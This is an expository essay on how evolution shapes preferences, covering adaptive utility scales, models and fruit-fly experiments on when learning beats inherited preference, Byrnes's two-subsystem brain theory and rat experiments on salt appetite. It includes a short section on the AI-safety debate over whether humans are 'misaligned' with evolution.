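In the discussion so far, the utility of a given amount of food has stayed the same. Netzer (2009) argues in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* that the optimal hedonic utility function, which measures pleasure, rises most steeply where an individual has to choose often and where mistakes do most harm to fitness. Robson and Samuelson (2011) explain in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that it can't be steep everywhere because the brain can produce sensations only within certain limits of strength. People are also liable to confuse two options with nearly the same utility, so the best use of the limited scale is to spread out the utilities of the options a person actually faces.

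Robson and Robalino show how this works with an animal that can tell only whether a meal is above or below some threshold. It chooses between two meals and guesses if both are on the same side. The best threshold is the median meal. Both meals then fall on the same side half the time, and half of those guesses are wrong, so the animal makes a mistake in 25% of its choices. Suppose food becomes more plentiful, so that 90% of meals are above the old threshold. The error rate rises to ½ × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 41%, and the animal can bring it back to 25% by moving the threshold to the new median. An animal with nine thresholds does best to place them so that a tenth of meals fall into each interval, which reduces the error rate to 5%. It reaches this arrangement by moving two thresholds slightly closer together whenever a meal falls between them, which concentrates thresholds where meals are most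 common.

Some evidence suggests that brains contain such a scale. Robson and Robalino describe a study in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz inferred two monkeys' utility functions for juice from their choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts. When the monkeys received juice unexpectedly, their dopamine neurons fired at rates that closely matched those functions. This supports the idea that utility has a physical counterpart, but it does not by itself show that the scale moves, and researchers still disagree about what dopamine does. Work by Tremblay and Schultz is more directly relevant, and Robson and Samuelson cite it as evidence that neurons encode relative rather than absolute preferences.

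A moving scale can reverse an animal's preference between gambles even if the animal always prefers more food to less. In the limiting case of Robson and Robalino's model, with very many thresholds, a meal's utility is the share of meals that are smaller than it. Suppose meals are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A certain meal of 50 then has a utility of 0.5, while an even chance of 20 or 90 has an expected utility of 0.55, so an animal that used this scale for gambles would choose the gamble. In a lean season, nine meals in ten are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the rest between 50 and 100. The certain meal now has a utility of 0.9 and the gamble only (0.36 + 0.98)/2 = 0.67, so the animal would choose the certain meal. The rule stays constant, but the preference depends on the animal's state, which here is the range of meals it has come to expect from recent experience.

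Selection might even favour people who fail to foresee such changes. Robson and Samuelson start from Schkade and Kahneman's finding that people expect life in California to be much happier than elsewhere, although Californians report no greater satisfaction. In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person who foresaw how her utilities would adjust would make worse initial choices. Her fitness is therefore higher if the utilities that guide a choice differ from those she experiences afterwards.

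### Carrying out old adaptations

In all these models, individuals maximise a utility function, even if it does not depend on offspring alone. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead describe organisms as carrying out adaptations that worked for their ancestors. According to Vromen, they hold that people have many specialised psychological mechanisms, each responding to a particular kind of input. They argue that problems such as finding a mate and avoiding predators often have different best solutions, so a single general method would do worse than several specialised ones. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people struggle to apply a rule of logic but do much better when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social contract.

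Such mechanisms should work well in circumstances like those in which they evolved, but may work poorly in others. Vromen adds that they can produce new desires as well as new beliefs, depending on the situation. If so, desires aren't the fixed inputs to decision-making that Robson takes them to be. The mechanisms themselves might still be fixed, however, even if what a person wants depends on which ones are active.

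Contraception is a good test of whether people pursue fitness, because it lets them have sex without having children. If a couple's final goal were fitness, they would use it only when preventing a birth now would give them more descendants later. If they were instead acting on older adaptations, they would still want sex and might be glad to avoid the births.

Fewer births do not always mean lower fitness. Sterelny discusses the !Kung, foragers whose mothers leave long gaps between births. A mother who has to move with her group can't care for a second child until the first can travel unassisted, so having children in quicker succession might leave her with fewer survivors. Someone who believes that people maximise fitness could similarly argue that two well-supported children will eventually produce more descendants than five poorly supported ones. Counts of grandchildren and later descendants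 would have to confirm this. Rayo and Robson, who count offspring adjusted for quality, take the fall in fertility as incomes rose to be strong initial evidence that people now sacrifice offspring for other things. The fitness explanation is also hard to apply to couples who choose to have no children, unless they use their time and money to help relatives raise many more.

Sterelny thinks that what people wanted used to track fitness much more closely, though he does not think they ever aimed at it. In small traditional societies, children acquired most of their values from their parents and their parents' close associates. People with values that harmed reproduction had fewer children to pass them on to, and groups with harmful customs may have died out. Sterelny describes utility as "decoupled from fitness" in mass societies, where children learn more from peers and strangers, and competition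 between groups weeds out harmful customs less effectively.

He also points out that individual learning can't repair the link, because experience can correct people's beliefs about how to get what they want but has no comparable way to correct a want that lowers their fitness. A hunter who is wrong about where turtles feed will come home without one, and can change his mind. But if a woman comes to want a career more than children, and gets the career, then from her point of view nothing has gone wrong, so her experience gives her no reason to change what she wants.

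Some of this history is uncertain. Sterelny presents the declining resemblance between parents and children as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that the importance of group selection is controversial. The philosopher and economist Don Ross disagrees with him about the long run, and expects selection to remove values that reduce fitness. But the argument about learning doesn't depend on how quickly that happens.

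Sterelny wants to keep the economic models for mass societies, where people are still fairly good at getting what they want. He objects to models that simply write a cultural norm into the utility function. A strong preference for sons may be real, and a model that includes it may predict what parents do, but the model does not explain why they prefer sons. A theory that derives every preference from fitness does offer an explanation, although in mass societies the derivation often fails.

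### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

Writers on AI safety have argued about the same facts, because some of them treat human evolution as an analogy for training AI systems. They ask whether humans are "misaligned" with evolution, that is, whether selection for reproductive fitness produced creatures that pursue other things. Nate Soares argued that it did. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they invented condoms instead of starting to do these things for the sake of fitness.

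*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay that answers Soares, treats the number of copies of human genes as evolution's goal. By that measure humans have succeeded, scoring more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. The essay argues that intelligence could have led a species to stop reproducing and go extinct, but that we find no ruins left by such a species. Contraception is at least 5,000 years old, and the human population has grown anyway. The essay adds that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, do seem to aim at something like fitness.

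Critics replied in the comments that selection favours genes that increase their *share* of the population's genes, not their total number of copies. One of them described a gene that helps its carriers relative to everyone else but harms the whole species. Suppose that each individual reproduces alone, that non-carriers initially leave one offspring on average, and that carriers always leave 1.1 times as many as non-carriers. As the gene spreads, it lowers everyone's reproduction by up to 20%, but it keeps spreading because carriers still have more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone has it, its share is 100%, but each individual leaves only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring on average, so the population and the number of copies of the gene shrink towards extinction.

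On this view, humans are misaligned because many of them know they could increase their genes' share of the next generation and choose not to. Another commenter objected that share is a poor measure of success, since a gene that spread to everyone while cutting the population from a million to ten would count as completely successful. The critics accepted this implication because nothing in natural selection guards against extinction as such. The essay's author replied that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans are not a failure by it, and that selection between groups and species can also work against such genes. The critics thought this effect was much weaker than selection within a population.

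The critics also objected to inferring the goal from the result. If we assume that whatever extreme outcome a search produces was its goal, misalignment becomes impossible by definition. Fitting a utility function to choices after the fact has the same fault. The critics seem right about what selection within a population favours, and the essay seems right that human drives have so far produced a very large number of people. But a large population is not evidence that anyone was trying to produce one, since bacteria are far more numerous than humans and presumably have no goals at all.

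The decline in fertility may not last. One participant in the discussion suggested that groups with few children will shrink, and that selection will favour people who want children for their own sake rather than just wanting sex. This could happen if the desire for children is heritable and culture doesn't change too quickly for selection to act. Even then, these people would value children rather than reproductive fitness, and they might satisfy that value by adopting a child who shares none of their recent ancestry.

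## When natural selection favours learned preferences over fixed ones

An animal that inherits a liking for the right option can leave more descendants than one that tries to learn which option is right from its own few births. But taste, pain and hunger give much faster feedback than births, and many animals use that feedback to learn what to prefer. Al-Shawaf (2025) gives the standard definition of learning as a relatively stable or permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that results from experience. Learned preferences can differ from one environment to another, so finding any fixed part of an animal's values requires knowing when selection produces learners and what those learners still inherit.

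The ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that learning has the advantage when conditions change between generations but are regular within each one. The usual explanation covers only the first condition: learning helps when the environment changes, because an inherited preference suits the conditions of the past. Regularity matters too because, as *On the Evolution of Learning* points out, the past carries no information about the future in a completely unpredictable environment. There is then nothing to learn, and selection will not favour an ability that has drawbacks but no benefit.

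### A model with three numbers

Suppose an insect can lay her eggs on oranges or on pineapples, and only one of the two is good for her larvae. Preferring the right fruit is worth 1 to her and preferring the wrong one is worth 0. An inherited preference is right with probability q. A learner samples both fruits early on, and this experience correctly predicts the better fruit for the rest of her life with probability r. Learning costs c, in the same units, because sampling takes time and a brain that stores the results uses energy. On average, the insect with the inherited preference gets q and the learner gets r − c, so learning wins when

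r − c > q

If r = 0.95 and c = 0.10, the learner gets 0.85. She does worse than an insect whose inherited preference is right 90% of the time and better than one whose inherited preference is right 60% of the time. Experience improves her choice by r − q, but gaining it reduces what she gets by c. If the inherited preference is right 95% of the time, even infallible experience could improve her choice by only 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 she loses by gaining it.

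Change in the environment can lower both q and r, and the result depends on which of them falls further:

| Environment | q | r | Inherited preference gets | Learner gets (c = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange is always better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The better fruit can change between generations but lasts a lifetime; it is orange in 60% of generations | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The better fruit can change every day; it is orange on 60% of days | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

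The figure of 0.52 assumes that the days are independent. A learner who sticks with whichever fruit was better on her first day is right on a later day if both days favour orange or both favour pineapple, which has probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The better fruit changes most often in this environment, yet the inherited preference does better than learning, and would do so even if learning itself did not reduce fitness.

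Eliassen (2009) modelled animals searching for patches of food and compared learners with animals whose genes determine when they leave a patch. Learning was most efficient when experience gave reliable estimates of a patch's quality and conditions changed little or not at all over time.

The condition r − c > q compares averages, so it can understate the advantage of learning when a whole generation faces the same conditions. If every insect inherits a preference for orange, they all choose wrongly in a generation when pineapple is better. Growth compounds across generations, so the long-run rate depends on the geometric mean, which a single very bad generation lowers sharply. Suppose the right choice leaves 2 offspring, the wrong choice leaves 0.2, and learning reduces either number by 0.18 (a tenth of the difference, as before). With q = 0.9 and r = 0.95, insects with the inherited preference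 average 1.82 offspring and learners average 1.73. But in the long run, the insects with the inherited preference multiply by only 2^0.9 × 0.2^0.1, or about 1.59, per generation. If about 95% of learners are right in every generation, they multiply by 1.73 and eventually outnumber the others.

### Breeding flies that learn

Researchers can test these ideas in fruit flies by setting the regularities and waiting for selection to act. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment that ran for more than 50 generations. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations spent nine hours in a dark cage with a dish of orange jelly and a dish of pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then had fresh dishes without quinine. The next generation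 came only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine.

That fruit was orange in one generation and pineapple in the next. An inherited preference for either fruit therefore led flies to the right one half the time, while a fly that tasted the quinine could learn which fruit to avoid for the rest of the day. Eight control populations lived under the same conditions but never encountered quinine.

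At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the flies in the selected populations consistently laid more eggs on the right fruit than the control flies. Their inherited preference had not changed, since without quinine they divided their eggs between the fruits as the control flies did. The selected flies also learned to avoid apple or tomato, which had not been used in their selection.

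The control flies could learn too, but they were slower and forgot sooner. The selected flies changed their choice of fruit after 45 minutes with quinine, while the control flies needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After 315 minutes, both groups avoided the fruit paired with quinine equally. When Mery trained both groups until they performed equally well and then made them wait, the selected flies still showed an effect of the training after three hours, whereas the control flies showed none after two. Learning also had disadvantages. The larvae of the selected flies competed less well than control larvae, and flies that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs.

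Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that learning can evolve even where the same choice is right in every generation, which the model might seem to rule out. For 47 generations they bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. In half of the populations in each group, the flies first encountered quinine on the other fruit, so they could learn to avoid that fruit. The rest had only their inherited preference to guide them. By generation 46, the populations that had the opportunity to learn had become better at learning, whichever fruit they were bred from, and the others had not.

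This result fits the model if q measures how often the inherited preference is right, rather than how constant the environment is. The original flies laid about 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple. Their inherited preference was therefore a poor guide in either environment, however constant it was, and learning could improve on it. Mery and Kawecki note that the theorist Daniel Papaj had predicted this in 1994. On his argument, the advantage of learning should disappear once the inherited preference is nearly perfect. After almost 50 generations the flies were still far from that point, and Mery and Kawecki suggest that they may never be able to reach it. (An accident with insecticide at generation 27 killed 14 of the 39 populations, so the later comparisons depend on few of them.)

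Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) ran a more direct test in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a thesis that Stephens supervised. The experiment followed flies over 30 generations and varied q and r separately, by changing how constant the best action was across generations and how reliable a fly's experience was. Whether learning evolved depended on both variables together. The condition r − c > q implies this, because the better the inherited preference is, the more reliable experience must be for learning to evolve. There is still little evidence, and Dunlap and Stephens (2009) remarked in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that biologists had few hard facts about how learning evolves.

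### Learning changes what the genes come to supply

In Mery and Kawecki's experiment, the opportunity to learn also affected how the inherited preference evolved. Where orange was the right choice, populations that could learn evolved a weaker inherited preference for orange than those that could not, but where pineapple was the right choice, the populations that could learn evolved a stronger inherited preference for pineapple.

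Theorists had predicted both of these effects, and some models could produce either one, depending on their assumptions about fitness and the limits of learning. One argument was that learning slows the evolution of an inherited preference because an animal that learns can choose well whatever its genes. But a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan (1987) suggested that learning may speed up the evolution of the inherited response in a new environment, and Mery and Kawecki mention that a simulation by Ackley and Littman (1991) led to a similar prediction.

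Mery proposes that learning's effect on the evolution of inherited preferences depends on whether it shrinks or magnifies the differences on which selection acts. Suppose two flies inherit tendencies to lay 50% and 60% of their eggs on pineapple, and only eggs on pineapple survive. Without learning, the second fly leaves 1.2 times as many offspring as the first. If learning raises both to 80%, they leave the same number, and selection does not favour the second fly's inherited preference. If learning instead raises the first fly to 55% and the second to 77%, the second leaves 1.4 times as many, and her inherited preference spreads faster than it would without learning.

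We therefore can't neatly divide a preference into a part that evolution fixed and a part that experience added later. The strength of the inherited part depends on what the animal's ancestors were able to learn. Mery and Kawecki also found that flies whose ancestors had learned for dozens of generations to avoid orange were better at learning to avoid pineapple, a result that remains unexplained.

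### A head start in learning

Evolution also influences what an animal learns easily. Biologists call this *prepared learning*. In 1966 Garcia and Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet solution if it was followed by sickness but not if it was followed by an electric shock. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without experience, explains that rats do learn to connect shocks with sights and sounds. A plausible explanation is that taste was a good guide to poison but a poor guide to injury in the rats' evolutionary past. But Aimee Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2014) that such explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning that people came up with them only after they knew the result.

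Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, tested the idea by creating populations of flies that were prepared to learn from different experiences. In an experiment of this kind, described in Dunlap-Lehtilä's thesis, odour was a reliable signal for some populations and colour for others over 40 generations. Flies whose ancestors had lived with reliable odours learned about odours better than about colours, and reliable colours had the opposite effect.

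Is such preparation a fixed value or only a bias in learning? The learning rule from the example of the mouse and the cheese helps to separate them. Suppose an animal's value estimate for a fruit starts at V₀, the fruit always yields a reward of R, and each taste closes a fraction α of the gap between the estimate and the reward. After n tastes the estimate is

V = R + (V₀ − R)(1 − α)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only R. Any changes evolution made to the starting estimate V₀ or the learning rate α therefore have less and less effect.

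Imagine two flies that taste a bitter fruit with reward R = −1, both starting from an estimate of V₀ = 0. After one taste, a fast learner with learning rate α = 0.4 has an estimate of −0.4, and a slow learner with α = 0.1 has an estimate of −0.1. After 40 tastes, the slow learner has reached about −0.99 and the two flies are practically indistinguishable, much as Mery's selected and control flies were after 315 minutes. But a mutant fly that likes quinine would have R = +1. Its estimate would move towards +1 while the others moved towards −1, so more experience would increase the difference between them.

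By this criterion, the flies that learn easily about odours have a bias. They do not want odours for their own sake, and enough experience with reliable colours should bring them to the same preferences as other flies. The bias can still determine what an animal does for its whole life. A fly may die before it has enough experience to overcome the bias, or its starting estimate may be so low that it never tries the fruit and so cannot correct the estimate. In the extreme case, α is zero for some pairing of events, and experience has no effect. Garcia and Koelling's rats may have been close to this with taste and shock. Even then, the rats lacked the ability to predict a shock from a taste, and nothing in the result suggests that they minded shocks any less.

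### What a learner has to inherit

In the simple model, r is the probability that early experience predicts the better fruit. But an insect that tastes two fruits does not observe which of them is better for her larvae. She observes only which is bitter. Let b be the probability that bitterness marks the worse fruit, and s the probability that the fruit which is worse now will still be worse later. If she avoids the bitter fruit from then on, she is right when both of these hold, and also when both fail and the errors cancel out. So

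r = bs + (1 − b)(1 − s)

If b = 0.95 and s = 1, then r = 0.95, the value in the original example. If b = 0.5, then r = 0.5 for any s, so learning is useless even if the better fruit never changes during her life.

The learner cannot easily find out b for herself, because she would have to compare how her offspring fared on bitter fruit and on other fruit. But selection can produce an innate distaste for bitterness if bitterness has indicated bad food over many generations. Learned preferences therefore evolve where the better fruit keeps changing between generations but the link between taste and quality stays the same. The learner can do without an inherited preference between oranges and pineapples only because she inherits a reward function that guides her choice between them.

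Mery's flies illustrate this. Each fly learned which fruit to avoid that day, and selection changed how fast the flies learned and how long they remembered. Their aversion to quinine was inherited and did not change. They laid less than 2% of their eggs on the jelly containing it in the first generation, and avoided it just as strongly throughout. The experimenters made quinine mark the wrong fruit every time, so selection did not favour a weaker aversion. If quinine had marked the right fruit for 50 generations, the flies might have evolved to like it, or at least to ignore it.

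An animal might also revise its reward function during its own life. By the same reasoning, selection would favour this if the link between taste and quality changed from one generation to the next but held steady within a life. The animal would need another signal to detect when its tastes were misleading. A rat that avoids a sweet solution because it once fell ill after drinking it seems to use sickness in this way, although it may still like the taste and only have learned to expect illness. Another signal may in turn correct the rat's response to sickness, but the chain must end with a signal that the animal did not learn to care about.

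The argument shows that a learner must start with some inherited standard, but not that this standard stays fixed. Responses to taste and sickness could each modify the other over the years until neither taste nor sickness had the effect it had at birth. Ageing, injury or a drug could also alter the inherited signal without any learning.

### From the model to a species

To explain why a particular species learns one preference and inherits another, a biologist would need to know q, r and c for its ancestors. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* warns that the relevant kinds of change can be hard to identify and measure even in the present, and that theorists mean different things by "change" in different models. Inferring past change from whether a species learns today cannot test the model, because any observation would fit it. If a species learns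 what to eat, a biologist would conclude that its ancestors' food supply varied between generations, and would conclude the opposite if the species did not learn.

The right set of regularities doesn't guarantee a particular outcome either. Selection can only act on genetic differences that a population already has or that new mutations supply. Kawecki and Mery, in *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection for improved learning*, point out that two populations that start out identical are likely to diverge even under the same selection, because there are often several ways to adapt to the same conditions. Some of the flies that evolved in the laboratory can no longer be tested. According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition* page, Dunlap's group lost its populations when its laboratory shut down during the pandemic.

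Wild flies also live in less orderly surroundings than a cage with two dishes. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* supports the view that flies use learning outside the usual laboratory tests, but it describes the results of earlier field studies as mixed. In some, flies that had spent a week on one food were more attracted to it after their release, while in others, earlier experience of a food had no consistent effect. Even the positive results did not clearly show that the flies had learned which food was better, because those flies had experienced only one.

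To explain the human liking for sweetness this way, we would have to know how often sweet foods were good for our ancestors, how well a child's first meals predicted which foods would nourish it later, and how much the child lost by having to learn this. High values of q would explain why newborns already like sugar. But the explanation would be circular if we had estimated q from the newborns' liking.

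## Are innate drives the fixed part?

A fly learns which fruit to avoid by relying on an innate distaste for bitterness. People also start with many innate drives, including hunger, thirst, pain and a liking for sweetness. If these drives stay the same for life, they could be the fixed part of what a person wants, however much her tastes, plans and loyalties change. To test this idea, we need to know where the drives come from and what can alter them.

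### A brain in two parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out one of the most detailed versions of the idea. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that the genome builds ready for use. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Its connections start out random, so at first it produces nothing more useful than twitches. The "steering subsystem" is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, at the base of the brain. It controls reactions such as vomiting and goosebumps, and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem.

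On this account, squirrels and people have similar learning subsystems, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win status because their steering subsystems reward different things. The innate drives make up the reward function. The steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, so a person can change all her beliefs about money without changing the drives that first made her care about it.

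Byrnes's main argument is that the genome can't attach an innate reaction to a learned pattern. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is often a bird about to strike, so the mouse should run. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't determine in advance which neurons will store the pattern, or whether any will, so it can't connect them to the circuit for running. It has to build a separate detector. Brains do seem to process the senses twice. Visual signals go to the visual cortex and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, and taste signals to the gustatory cortex and the medulla. In fruit flies, odour signals go to the mushroom body, which learns, and to a region called the lateral horn.

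According to Byrnes, the neuroscientist David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* instead presents the duplication as a prime example of clumsy design resulting from evolution's lack of foresight. The wiring argument does give a good reason for having two systems, but it shows only that innate reactions need their own detectors. It doesn't show that these circuits never change or that the rest of the brain starts out blank.

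Much of the theory is still conjecture. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the previous chapter of his series, Byrnes offers as a hypothesis the claim that over 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk describes his theory as "far from validated in its details". The essay calls the steering subsystem "relatively static", able to rewire itself somewhat throughout life but much less than the cortex can. His division of the brain into two subsystems resembles Paul MacLean's discredited theory of a "reptilian brain" beneath newer layers, but Byrnes rejects MacLean's evolutionary story and argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

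Even if Byrnes is right, the drives may not be the same in everyone. He thinks high-functioning sociopaths lack some of the usual social instincts. A drive could therefore be constant over one person's life without being shared by the whole species.

### Counting kinds of neurons

Another argument for the division comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which group neurons by which genes are active in them. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neurons, although the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons.

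Chen and Macosko explain this pattern with Byrnes's division. A learning system can grow by adding copies of the same few components, because what it stores depends on experience, but each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. To swallow, for example, an animal has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with its breathing. They add that stimulating particular cell groups in these deep regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea in rodents, and that stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair and shame in people.

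We would expect this pattern if the genome specifies the steering subsystem in detail. But swallowing is not a value, and a region might have many cell types because it controls many reflexes rather than because it contains an elaborate reward function. A region with many cell types might also learn. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea and thank him for help during the writing.

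Chen and Macosko accept that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the balance between drives. They compare this to a computer program that updates its variables while its code stays the same. As an example of unchanging code, they describe caribou that time their migration by the length of the day. The plants the caribou eat respond to temperature, so as the climate has warmed, plant growth and migration no longer match in timing, but the caribou still migrate by day length.

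To test the comparison, we must be able to tell a change in a variable from a change in the code. The body's supply of sodium is a convenient variable because experimenters can lower it overnight and then let the animal restore it.

### From disgust to attraction

Rats normally find intensely salty water disgusting, but they want it when they are short of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so an experimenter can make a rat deficient for the first time in its life. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, did this with 12 rats that had learned what to expect from three metal levers:

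| Lever | What followed it in training | Response before depletion | Response when first depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Water three times as salty as the sea | Turned away and retreated | Approached, sniffed and nibbled |
| Sucrose | Sugar water | Approached and nibbled | No significant change |
| Control | Nothing | Almost never approached | No significant change |

The salt and sucrose levers came out of opposite walls, each with its own sound. A tube delivered the liquids into the rats' mouths, since rats don't usually drink such salty water by choice. During training, the rats sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together cause an appetite for salt. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sucrose.

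The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them also responded to the lever with the tongue and paw movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. When they received the salty water itself later that day, they made these movements about 40 times as often as before. In an overnight test with a weaker salt solution, they drank 20.7 ml, compared with 2.7 ml normally.

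The rats' responses to the other two levers rule out some alternative explanations. If the drugs had simply made the rats more active, they would probably have approached the control lever too. If the drugs had made every reward more attractive, the sucrose lever should also have become more attractive. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sucrose lever may have helped the rats treat a piece of metal as attractive, but this doesn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

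The rats also cannot have learned to like the lever from reward. When the lever first appeared, they had never tasted salt while short of sodium, so their estimate of its value should still have been negative. Further appearances without salt could have raised the estimate towards zero, because nothing unpleasant followed, but not above zero.

The rats had learned that the lever predicted a salty taste. They had never been short of sodium, so they couldn't have learned that salt is good for an animal that is, and that rule is presumably innate.

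The rule's location in the brain is less clear. Robinson and Berridge explain that aldosterone, a hormone that rises when sodium is low, acts on neurons in the brainstem and the amygdala. Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem. This doesn't refute his division, since a region that learns can still have built-in hormone receptors, but the rule may not belong entirely to either subsystem.

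The reversal also doesn't affect all of a rat's behaviour. In some earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, sodium-depleted rats didn't perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it while depleted. A cue for salt can become attractive at once, but rats may need to taste salt again before they take actions that depend on its remembered value.

### How need can reverse the sign

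*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea behind Robinson and Berridge's explanation to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Toates suggested in the 1980s that how strongly a cue motivates an animal depends on both what the animal has learned and its bodily state when it meets the cue.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, expressed this idea mathematically. Let r be the reward that an animal associates with a cue, and let κ (kappa) be a positive number that represents its current bodily state. If we leave out rewards expected later, the attraction of the cue is either

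κ × r or r + log κ

If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both formulas give r. A stronger appetite means a larger κ.

In one of their simulations, a salty taste has a value of −1.3 and κ rises as high as 5. With natural logarithms, the second formula gives

−1.3 + log 5 = −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3

The cue was repulsive and is now attractive, although r has not changed. The first formula would give 5 × (−1.3) = −6.5, so the rat would avoid the lever more than before. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply when a need makes a good thing better, and add when it makes a bad thing good.

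Multiplying the values by a negative number would also reverse their sign, but it would turn the worst option into the best. Suppose three salt solutions have values of −0.5, −0.9 and −1.3. Multiplying by −1 makes the last one the most attractive. Adding 1.6 to each instead gives 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues consider this more realistic, because the option an animal liked best often remains the best after all the values have changed.

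They also describe recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward. Neurons there fired strongly at a tone that predicted sugar but not at one that predicted intense salt. After the rats became short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, even before the rats had tasted salt again.

The model can fit a wide range of results because researchers choose the formula that suits the case, and the model does not specify how large κ should be for a given shortage of sodium. The underlying rule would be constant only if the same shortage always produced the same κ.

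Drugs may change κ for much longer than a shortage of sodium does. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats received repeated large doses of amphetamine, and a month later their neurons responded more strongly to a cue for sugar. Because this change persisted long after the drug had worn off, it looks more like a change in the rule itself, though we could also treat "sensitised by amphetamine" as one more bodily state and say that the rule is constant.

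### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains more directly why the value of salt depends on the body. The theory defines reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, apply it to sodium. If h is the body's sodium level and h* is the ideal level, a "drive" function D measures the gap between them. A drink that adds K units of sodium gives a reward of

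r = D(h) − D(h + K)

Suppose that D is the square of the gap, that the ideal level is 10, and that a drink adds 2:

| Level before drinking | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is very rewarding to a sodium-depleted rat and unpleasant to one with enough sodium. The formula is the same in every row, so the reward function has not changed.

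Brain recordings are consistent with this reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level. When the rats were short of sodium, salt produced higher peaks than sugar had. The paper adds that, as far as its authors know, no other food can be a punishment in one bodily state and a reward in another. Salt may therefore be an unusually favourable case for theories in which need reverses the value of a reward.

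A rat tastes a drink before its body absorbs the sodium, so in Duriez and colleagues' model the animal calculates reward from an estimate of K based on taste. The estimate starts at an innate value, and experience can correct it. This explains why sodium-depleted rats without earlier experience like lithium chloride, which contains no sodium, as much as ordinary salt. The two probably taste alike to a rat. The innate estimate therefore makes the rat pursue a taste that usually goes with sodium, rather than sodium itself.

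In Duriez and colleagues' equations, the reward from salt reverses as soon as the animal becomes depleted of sodium, but the learned value of an action changes only after the animal performs it. A rat that learned to value the drink at −4 when it had plenty of sodium still values it at −4 when it first becomes depleted. To approach the lever immediately, the rat would have to recalculate the value from the taste it expects and its present need, much as Zhang and colleagues propose.

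### Whether the rule itself can move

In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the rats' desires reversed overnight, while the rule linking sodium shortage to the value of salt seems to have stayed the same. If so, their liking for salt is a state-dependent preference, like the thirsty woman's preference for water, and should disappear once they have enough sodium again.

Robinson and Berridge tested the rats again five days later, after the rats had been given free access to salt and their sodium levels had recovered. The salt lever lost much of its attraction, but the rats only partly returned to avoiding it. The depletion may have changed the rule slightly. But the rats had also tasted the intense salt while they needed it, so they now had pleasant memories of it as well as unpleasant ones. Those memories could explain the difference even if the rule had not changed.

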